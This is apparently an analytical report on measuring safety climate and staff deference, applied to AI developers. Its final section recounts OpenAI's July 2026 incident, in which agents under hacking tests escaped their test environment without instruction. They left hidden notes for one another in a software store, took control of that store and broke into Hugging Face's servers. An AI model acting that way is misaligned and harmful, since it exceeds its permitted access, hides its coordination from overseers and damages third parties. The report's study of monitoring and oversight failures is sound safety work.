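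Despite these problems, researchers still often measure safety climate and injuries at the same time. For example, Shabani, Moen and colleagues (2025) questioned 321 production workers at four sites in Tanzania for *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*. Min, Jang and colleagues (2024) did the same with Korean workers in *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*. Such studies can show that climate and injuries go together, but not which came first.

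### Evidence from military squadrons

The US Navy provides an unusually good test because it surveys its aircrews, records accidents by strict rules and has enough serious accidents to analyse. *An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) used 23,442 survey responses to predict later accidents. It counted accidents that caused at least $200,000 of damage, a death, a permanent disability or the hospitalisation of three or more people.

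Many aircrew had answered carelessly, giving the same answer to almost every question, so the researchers kept only responses from people who had taken enough time over the survey. They also cut the questionnaire from 61 questions to the 12 whose answers varied enough to be useful. Then they divided each squadron's history into periods of up to nine months. Of the 531 periods, 70 ended in an accident.

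Their statistical model used the survey answers and the type of aircraft. The tenth of periods it rated most dangerous ended in an accident 34% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the tenth it rated safest. The model has a 71% chance of rating a period that ended in an accident as more dangerous than one that did not.

Much of that result comes from differences between types of aircraft. Large transport and surveillance planes had an accident in about 5% of periods, and fighter squadrons in about 17%. We calculate from the study's counts that someone who knew only the type of aircraft would get the comparison right about 62% of the time. The survey raised this to 71%, but even that gain is probably overstated, because the researchers used the same data to choose the best questions and to test them.

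Only 3 of the 12 questions helped predict accidents. Squadrons had fewer accidents if their members agreed more strongly that commanders checked whether aircrew were qualified to fly, or that safety was an integral part of flying. But for both questions, the difference in accident rates between the highest-scoring quarter of squadron periods and the rest was not statistically significant.

The third question asked whether persistently breaking the rules would damage someone's career. The researchers expected agreement to go with fewer accidents, but it went with more. Accidents followed 23% of periods in the quarter with the strongest agreement and 10% of the others. The researchers suspect that blame and punishment do not help safety. Fighter squadrons were more common in the first group, which explains part of the gap, but even among fighter squadrons, those with strong agreement had more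 accidents (26% against 11%). Another possibility is that commanders threaten punishment more often when they already have a problem with rule-breaking.

O'Connor and colleagues concluded that safety climate and safety performance are only weakly related. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation* (2011), their review of 23 studies of aviation questionnaires, found too little evidence that the questionnaires could distinguish safer groups from less safe ones.

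A larger study of the US Air Force had more encouraging results. Socias-Morales, Haas and colleagues (2024), in *The association between safety climate and noncombat injury events*, analysed 209,658 responses from 1,547 squadrons. After allowing for squadron size, they found that squadrons with an average score one point higher for leadership and communication, on a scale from 1 to 5, had 60% fewer injuries. A full point is a big difference between two squadrons' averages. If the same relationship holds for smaller differences, a score 0.2 points higher would go with about 17% fewer injuries (0.40^0.2 ≈ 0.83).

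The Air Force researchers added up injuries and averaged survey answers over the same five years, so their study cannot show which came first. They also analyzed mechanics, aircrew and office staff together. If mechanics get hurt more often and are also less happy with their leaders, part of the link would come from the kind of work they do. The naval study is smaller but fits an assessor's question better, because it measured climate first and accounted for aircraft type.

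### What the studies leave out

Most of the injuries in this research are very different from a catastrophe. Many studies include slips, cuts and other injuries that need only first aid. When Beus and colleagues looked only at injuries that US employers must record, the correlation with an earlier climate score was −0.08, compared with −0.26 in studies that also counted less serious ones. The −0.08 comes from two samples with 50 groups, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, these results don't support the idea that climate scores predict severe harm as well as they predict minor injuries. Payne et al. are among the few who studied process safety incidents, in their case in the chemical industry. The naval accidents were also serious, but neither kind of event is close to a catastrophe caused by an AI system.

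The same workers often supply both the climate score and the injury count. Someone who is angry with their employer may give low marks for safety and also remember more injuries, which would make the link look stronger than it is. In the meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, 92% of the individual-level measures of safe behaviour and injuries came from workers' own reports. For groups, however, the link was −0.42 with official records and −0.21 with workers' own reports, although the second figure came from only two samples. So this bias probably does not explain the whole result.

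Official records have the opposite weakness. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* (2023) cites research that found more under-reporting where the safety climate was poor. If workplaces with a poor climate leave more injuries unreported, their records look too good, and the real link between climate and injuries is stronger than the measured one.

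For anyone interested in deference, the biggest gap is that few studies separate it from the rest of safety climate. Beus and colleagues did analyse some parts of climate separately, with injuries measured later:

| Part of climate | Data | Correlation with later injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' commitment to safety | 10 samples, 431 groups | −0.30 |
| Safety reporting | 3 samples, 139 groups | −0.30 |
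| Safety communication | 4 samples, 96 groups | +0.19 |

The reporting figure somewhat supports the idea that openness reduces harm. The communication figure points in the opposite direction, but with so few groups this could be due to chance. Neither figure measures whether people contradict a superior. In the naval study, a question about good communication up and down the chain of command did not help predict accidents.

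The Air Force survey comes closer, since it asks whether leaders encourage people to report safety problems without fear. But the researchers combined the answers with others about morale, teamwork and whether leaders care about people's quality of life. The combined score correlated at 0.91 with the squadron's score for handling errors, so the researchers could not tell which of the two mattered. Engemann's meta-analysis of 41 papers found that support from the organisation had the strongest relationship with staff pressing for safety improvements. That finding is useful to a manager who wants people to speak up, but it does not show how many accidents they prevent by doing so.

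### What a bad score is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of teams have a serious incident in a year. A poor score flags 70% of those teams in advance, but also flags 30% of the teams that will have no incident. Among 1,000 teams the results are:

| | Serious incident | No serious incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

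A flagged team has a 70/340, or about 21%, chance of having an incident, compared with 30/660, or 4.5%, for other teams. The correlation between being flagged and having an incident in this table is 0.25, about the same strength as the link that Beus and colleagues found with later injuries. The example therefore gives a realistic sense of how well a score of this quality can predict incidents.

Scores can help an assessor decide which teams to visit. An assessor who has time to visit 340 teams and picks them at random will reach about 34 of the 100 that are heading for an incident. Visiting the flagged teams instead will reach 70. A visit takes little effort and does no harm to a team that turns out to be fine. Punishing the managers of flagged teams would be harder to justify, since 79% of those teams would have had no serious incident anyway.

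The rarer the harm, the less a flag reveals. If only 1 team in 1,000 were heading for a catastrophe and the score were just as good, the chance for a flagged team would be

(0.001 × 0.70) / (0.001 × 0.70 + 0.999 × 0.30) ≈ 0.23%

That is about 1 in 430. It is more than twice the average risk, but no board could treat the flag as a forecast.

The score is also a poor way to rank companies. Imagine two AI companies with 40 teams each. At Company A, 10% of teams will have a serious incident, and at Company B 20% will. The expected share of flagged teams is

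Company A: 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 30% = 34%

Company B: 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 30% = 38%

Company B is twice as dangerous, but the expected gap between the two companies' scores is only 4 percentage points. With 40 teams at each company, the gap has a standard error of almost 11 points. Company B would have fewer flagged teams than the safer company in about three comparisons out of ten. A small difference in how freely staff criticise their employer could also eliminate the gap.

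### Why seven companies are too few

A regulator might hope to check the questionnaire by comparing companies. Suppose seven frontier AI developers use the same one. The regulator ranks them by score and, a year later, by how few serious incidents they had. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies. For seven companies, the denominator is 7 × 48 = 336. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, ρ must reach about 0.79, so the squared differences can add up to at most 12.

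With only seven companies, the two rankings must match closely for the correlation to be significant. If the company with the best score came fourth on incidents and the other six stayed in the same order, the squared differences would add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the correlation would be just strong enough to be significant. If it came fifth, ρ would fall to 0.64 and the result would no longer be significant.

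If the true correlation were as weak as 0.24, a study of seven companies would find a significant result less than one time in ten. The regulator would need about 134 companies for an 80% chance of finding it, and there are far fewer frontier developers than that. Finding no link would therefore not be evidence that the questionnaire is useless. A significant result would not prove much either, because the companies also differ in size, products and willingness to disclose incidents, and seven cases are too few to control for these differences.

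Waiting longer helps only a little. Five years of data would give 35 yearly results, but from the same seven companies. Several companies may also have no serious incident in most years, and the regulator could not rank those companies against one another.

### A test that could work

A workable test at frontier AI developers would compare teams, because there are many more teams than companies. The design proposed here would need 134 teams, and seven companies contributing 20 each would provide 140. Analysts would compare each team only with others in its own company, so it would not matter if staff at one company were generally more critical than at another. Scores from very small teams are less reliable, so with only three answers per team the study would need about 200 teams.

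Serious incidents are too rare to serve as the outcome, even with 140 teams, so the test would use near misses, which are more common. For example, a team might discover just before a release that it had run a safety test on the wrong version of the model. According to CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a study for the US Department of Defense, analysing near misses may reveal precursors that they share with real accidents. The test would assume that they share precursors, so a score that predicts near misses might still fail to predict a catastrophe.

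As a second outcome, the researchers could count the possible safety problems that staff took more than five working days to escalate after they first appeared in a log. They would then have to leave those delays out of the team's score, because otherwise the score and the outcome would partly measure the same thing.

Voluntary reports can mislead, so auditors who don't know the survey scores would count near misses in a random sample of each team's logs. They would divide that count by the number of tests or releases the team handled, since busy teams have more chances to make mistakes.

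*Enhancing hospital safety* (2025) cites research by Singer and colleagues in which a good safety climate went with fewer patient safety events, particularly when the high ratings came from frontline staff. An AI team's safety culture score should therefore come from the people who do the testing, with managers' answers kept separate.

The companies would repeat the survey every quarter for a year, and the auditors would examine the quarter after each survey. The analysts could then fit two equations:

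Near misses next quarter = *a* + *b* × score now + *c* × near misses now + *d* × type of work

Score next quarter = *e* + *f* × near misses now + *g* × score now

If *b* is negative, teams with better scores later have fewer near misses than teams with the same recent record and the same kind of work. *f* shows whether near misses change what people later report about the climate. A year of data would give 560 team-quarters, about the same as the number of periods in the naval study. Quarters from the same team are alike, however, so they contain less information than 560 separate teams would.

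Even a clearly negative *b* would not prove that the climate prevents near misses, because a release deadline could make staff both unhappy and careless. The study of job stress found that safety climate affected accident risk only through stress. The analysts should therefore also record each team's workload and release dates.

Before the auditors open any logs, the researchers should register their predictions with someone outside the companies. They should write down which questions they will use, which score counts as poor, and how many more near misses they expect in teams with poor scores. Otherwise they could search the results for whichever questions and cutoff happened to match the near misses.

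The registered prediction should also have to beat a simpler one that doesn't use the survey. In the naval study, the type of aircraft accounted for much of the predictive success. At an AI company, the type of work and last quarter's near misses may predict next quarter's near misses almost as well as any survey. If adding the survey doesn't improve the prediction, the company can stop asking staff to complete it.

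Deference should be tested separately from general safety climate. The survey would include questions about both the general climate and the last time someone disagreed with a superior. Analysts would then check whether, among teams with the same general climate, those that defer more to mistaken superiors have more near misses or later escalations. If they don't, a general climate survey would predict these outcomes just as well.

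The test also has to allow for managers who act on a poor score and prevent the harm it predicted. If a company cannot help all the teams with poor scores at once, it could draw lots to decide which get help first. The teams still waiting would show how well the score predicts near misses when nobody acts on it. Comparing the two groups would show whether the help works. If the company found a specific danger in a waiting team, it would still need to act at once, even though this would make the comparison less exact.

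## What is known about silence and deference inside AI companies today?

Until someone runs a test like that, outsiders have to judge AI companies by a few surveys, the companies' own documents and what staff say in public. The table grades this evidence only on what it shows about silence and deference.

| Evidence | What it records | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| A PR firm's survey | Answers from "AI workers" | Not at all without details of the sample |
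| A nonprofit's survey of six developers | Answers from staff who chose to take part | Useful for why people keep quiet, but not for how many do |
| Ratings of safety policies | What companies promise in writing | Good for the promises, poor for behaviour |
| Accounts by people who left | Particular events and disagreements | Fair for the events, weak on how common they are |
| The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI | What the company did, and two accounts of why | Good for the main events, but the reason is in dispute |
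| Petitions and public criticism | What staff will say openly | Good for views on long-term risk, weak on daily work |

### Two surveys of AI workers

The most striking but least reliable figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a public relations firm, reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares.

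Those reasons are plausible, but a reader can't interpret the 82% without knowing how many people answered, where they worked and how Movchan found them. An "AI worker" could be a researcher at Anthropic or someone who adds chatbots to shopping websites. If Movchan advertised a survey about silence, people with experience of it would have been more likely to answer.

The question has problems too. It covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so a person who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count towards a headline about safety. As Mousicos reports it, the question also had no time limit. Suppose a worker has a 2% chance of holding back a concern at any one meeting. After 85 meetings, the chance of having done so at least once is

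1 − 0.98^85 ≈ 82%

and the chance of having done so more than once is about 51%, close to Movchan's 54%. The survey's figures could therefore come from a workplace where people hold back at only one meeting in fifty. Nor would a correct 82% show that AI companies are worse than others, since Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found a similar share (85%) in their 2003 study of employee silence.

Movchan is paid to get clients into the news. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the firm pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with computer-generated faces. This is a good reason not to take the firm's methods on trust, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the survey.

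The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI company staff, designed its 2026 survey more carefully. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. They are more about silence and unheeded warnings than about deference.

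Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI also promises not to rank companies, so staff have less reason to make their own employer look better or worse than it is. But this also means a board or regulator can't use the results to find out which company has a problem.

To keep outsiders from answering, AIWI recruits through entry points it can verify, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and looks for inconsistent responses. Former employees could also answer those questions, but this approach means nobody has to show identification. AIWI tells staff that it collects no metadata, but also that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The data may be harmless, but a nervous engineer who notices the contradiction may quit the survey.

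The number of people who answer also limits what AIWI can conclude. In a post quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, which would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If 500 out of 15,000 staff answered the survey and 200 of them said they kept quiet, the share of all staff who kept quiet could be anywhere from 1% to 98% without assumptions about the other 14,500. AIWI plans to publish a report, and its most useful findings will probably be the reasons staff give and the channels they distrust.

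### What companies promise in writing

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies for the organisation SaferAI. These policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, describe how a company intends to identify and control catastrophic risks. The scores are based on company documents, so they don't depend on who answers a survey. The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score given on each criterion would have reached 54% overall.

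Risk culture is one of six parts of the assessment's governance section, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The median score for the whole section was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

All these scores are based on what companies write down, not what their staff do. Stelling and colleagues list this among their limitations, and add that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company could raise its score by copying a competitor's paragraph on speaking up, without making its testers any more willing to do so. BP had a policy of not punishing genuine mistakes, but staff at Texas City were still afraid to report incidents. A company whose researchers argue freely with the chief executive could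 also score poorly because it has no written policy on speaking up.

An assessor can still learn something about deference from what the policies leave out. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. A tester who wants to stop a training run may then have no named person to go to, and a manager can refuse the request without breaking any rule.

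Policies are also dated, so an outsider without access to the company can compare the latest version with the first, which can help detect normalisation of deviance. Stelling and colleagues did this and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Some of these changes may have been sensible, but an outsider can't easily tell without a published explanation. They also note that a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Such fines may lead companies to keep their commitments or to make vaguer ones.

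The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six areas, many of them outside the frameworks. The index gives a fuller picture of a company, but outside graders still can't see whether the person who ran a test speaks at the release meeting.

### What people said when they left OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI had been laying the foundations for safe deployment, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*. Leike had evidently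 told his superiors what he thought, so his complaint is about unheeded warnings rather than silence.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that eight people known for their safety concerns had recently left. Among those who gave reasons was Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and that he had given up equity to be free to criticise it.

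His choice points to a bias in the public record. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and Altman admitted that its documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said it should never have been there and that he had not known about it. His admission is strong evidence that the provision existed, because it embarrassed him. If people who needed the money kept quiet, outsiders heard too little criticism from those years, mainly from people who could afford to speak.

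In June 2024, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees called for better protection for whistleblowers. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports that several current employees endorsed the group's letter anonymously because, according to Kokotajlo, they feared retaliation.

Former employees have first-hand knowledge, but they may be bitter, and people who leave on good terms seldom publish a statement. Former employees' accounts also go out of date. More recently, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An accusation in a lawsuit is little evidence by itself, but a court case may reveal minutes and messages that outsiders could not otherwise read.

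### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on "monitorability", or keeping an AI model's reasoning visible to people. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and staff can search this text for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers worried that new designs would produce less of this text.

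The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

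Korbak, meanwhile, was working with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the July incident, in which the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a software company. METR hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

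On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak, and some of the people they called in had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

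The next table gives the researchers' side. It draws on Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter to OpenAI's safety committees (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and KJZZ's NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
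| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked the IT team to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident |

All three deny being the source of The Information's story, and so does Greenblatt. In a post quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

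OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, reproduced by Financial Express, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also mentioned an unspecified "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They wrote that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox itself.

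Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and other developers also guard the designs of their models. For example, when Anthropic agreed to give METR staff nearly the same access as an employee, it excluded information on model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Disappearing messages also make it hard for a company to check what someone has passed on. But the researchers' jobs required them to talk to outsiders, and they say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

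Records could settle some of the dispute. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers write that the company was developing them "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. An independent reviewer could read the dated versions of the policies. The reviewer could also find out whether OpenAI had punished other staff who used disappearing messages, which Korbak describes as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many colleagues had used them and kept their jobs, that part of the company's explanation would look weaker.

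According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three dismissed people had shared and with whom. They also asked why OpenAI considered this a reason for dismissal and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November.

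### What colleagues may have learned from it

Whether other OpenAI staff now keep quiet depends less on why Korbak lost his job than on why they think he did. If they believe he lost it for talking to METR, they will be careful around METR, even if OpenAI had a good reason that it can't disclose. The company's discretion may protect the people involved, but it also keeps colleagues from learning what they are allowed to do. As the three researchers put it, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is".

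The evidence that staff have become more afraid is thin. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The account is second-hand and comes from someone with a stake in the dispute, though frightened staff would be unlikely to confirm it under their own names. thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly on the case. They may have been afraid, or may have thought it wrong to discuss a colleague's dismissal.

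If OpenAI had surveyed its staff before September, it could have repeated the questions in October and compared the answers. It could have asked separately about raising a concern with a manager, a senior executive and an approved outside assessor, because staff may have become wary only of outsiders, and a single question about speaking up would miss that.

Such a comparison should cover only people who were there both times. If three members of a team of ten each raise five objections a quarter and the other seven raise one each, the total is 22. If those three leave, the total falls to 7, even though the remaining members object as often as before. That is a loss for safety, but it calls for a different response than if everyone on the team had become frightened.

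Outside assessors might hear about such fears in person. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose researchers will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also keep out a tester's private fear of a manager, which nobody can confirm from another source.

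### Staff who criticise their employer in public

There is also good evidence that some staff speak out. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, staff at the leading developers signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to slow the development of advanced AI. Wang counted 1,386 signatories, and Korbak and colleagues say 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Weeks later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned of the danger of human extinction.

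Some people have criticised their employer publicly without leaving. While working at OpenAI, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Such openness is unusual in a hazardous industry. The public mostly learned what staff feared at Texas City, on Deepwater Horizon and at Boeing after people had died.

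The researchers also wrote in their letter that, until their own dismissal, staff at OpenAI could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. OpenAI's research leaders similarly described daily debates that were "often spirited and highly critical". The researchers had some reason to stress this openness, since it supports their claim that they had acted normally. But because both sides of a bitter dispute agree on it, it is probably true, at least for the research staff they knew. Engineers who keep a training run on schedule may have a different experience.

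In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that open objections have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort involved, partly because companies fear losing staff who decide that their employer is in the wrong. This is an opinion, and successes are easier to remember than objections that led nowhere. But fear of losing staff is a plausible mechanism, because a researcher whom several companies want to hire can take risks that a refinery worker often can't.

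The number of signatures is still a poor measure of independence. If Wang's guess is right, at least nine in ten employees did not sign, and many of them may simply have disagreed with the petition. People can also sign in support of a superior. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer. They openly defied the board, but in support of their chief executive, and some may have signed because it would have been awkward to be among the few who refused.

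### Would the same people stop tomorrow's run?

People who sign a petition for a slowdown are asking a government to act on the whole industry. They don't have to tell their own managers that this week's work is unsafe, and if the petition succeeds, competitors have to slow down too. They also act alongside many others, as Milgram's participants did when their fellow teachers rebelled. After Coxon's resignation, even Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing, so by then employees who supported it were hardly contradicting their leaders.

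An engineer who wants to halt a training run has to confront a particular person, who may have promised to deliver the model next month. Most of the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson found would lead the engineer to wait, but few of them apply to signing a petition about the future of humanity.

People who are willing to sign could still be more willing than others to stop a run. Those who sign under their own names have already taken some risk and know that others share their worries. But a signatory who believes in the company's mission may accept a shortened test, and others may feel they have done enough by signing.

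Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models months before the July incident, according to the lawmakers' letter that Constantin describes. Two cases are too few to establish how common such objections to ongoing work are, or whether the same people raise them and sign petitions.

An anonymous survey could test the link. It would ask whether people had publicly called for slower development, and what they did the last time they saw a reason to stop or delay a run. Here are some invented results for 200 employees:

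| | Signed the petition | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 60 | 140 |
| Saw a reason to stop or delay a run | 30 | 35 |
| Said nothing about it | 12 | 14 |
| Silent, as a share of all employees | 20% | 10% |
| Silent, as a share of those who saw a reason | 40% | 40% |

The signatories noticed more problems than their colleagues but were exactly as likely to keep quiet about them. They look twice as timid only when silence is measured against all employees. In this example, signing the petition would therefore not indicate whether someone was ready to stop a run. If only 6 of the 30 signatories (20%) had kept quiet, a board would have some reason to welcome a long list of signatures. But in groups this small, the difference between 20% and 40% could be due to chance, and several companies would have to pool their answers to find out.

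## Would these measures have given warning of OpenAI's July 2026 incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. Some staff had seen early signs of the behaviour more than six weeks earlier, so a survey, an observer or the company's records might have revealed a problem in time.

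### What staff knew, and when

The main source is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026. Most of it describes what the agents did, but a few sentences cover what people saw and decided. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some had found a way to leave notes for one another in an internal software store. OpenAI calls this their message board.

| Date | What staff knew or did | Days before the intrusion |
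|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have | 46 |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert, traced it to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the software store, and rebuilt it. The leaders responsible did not know about the message board | 6 to 5 |
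| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | 4 |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | 0 |
| 17 July | OpenAI, having read that Hugging Face had been attacked, asked as a customer whether its own data was safe | – |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible | – |

The intrusion came on July 11, 46 days after the first observation in late May and 14 days after the decision not to stop the test. OpenAI identified its own role 9 days after the intrusion, or 55 days after the first observation. The date of the first observation is approximate, so the 46-day and 55-day figures could be off by a few days.

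On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were using the software store as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed. Two groups of employees had seen it by then, but the information had not reached the people who had to decide whether testing could safely resume.

OpenAI's admissions are believable because they are unflattering, but its report leaves out why people acted as they did. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it contains essentially no employee reasoning. The outside investigation does not fill this gap, because it did not examine staff decisions. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying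 the agents' behavior between 26 June and 13 July, a period that excludes the May observation. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had set the scope itself.

### The emails to executives

Months before the incident, at least two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a September 2026 New York Times article that DT Next reprinted. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Two employees also told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

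A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises "a need to move faster". The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for some caution about its report, but its reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly certain. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word.

The warning was about the right problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, the company already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most use of its internal coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

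### Silence, routine or misunderstanding?

| Event | Most likely explanation | What the public record does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about monitoring | Unheeded warning | When the employees wrote, and whether executives gave fuller reasons elsewhere |
| May observation | No verdict possible | Whether the team told anyone who could act |
| Advice on 27 June not to stop | Lack of understanding or routine adherence | Why staff thought it safe to continue, and whom they advised |
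| Leaders' failure to see the danger on 5–6 July | Lack of understanding | Why they had not heard what on-call staff found in June |
| Return to testing on 7 July | Possibly routine adherence | Whether anyone argued for waiting |

The emails are the clearest case. The executives responded to a concern about whether the monitoring was good enough by citing a release date, which is a reason to hurry but not a reasoned answer to that concern.

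The May observation may have been a case of silence, in which the team told nobody, or an unheeded warning, in which the team told a manager who did nothing. The team may also have thought the behaviour was harmless and so had no concern to raise. OpenAI says in its post that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident, which fits all three possibilities.

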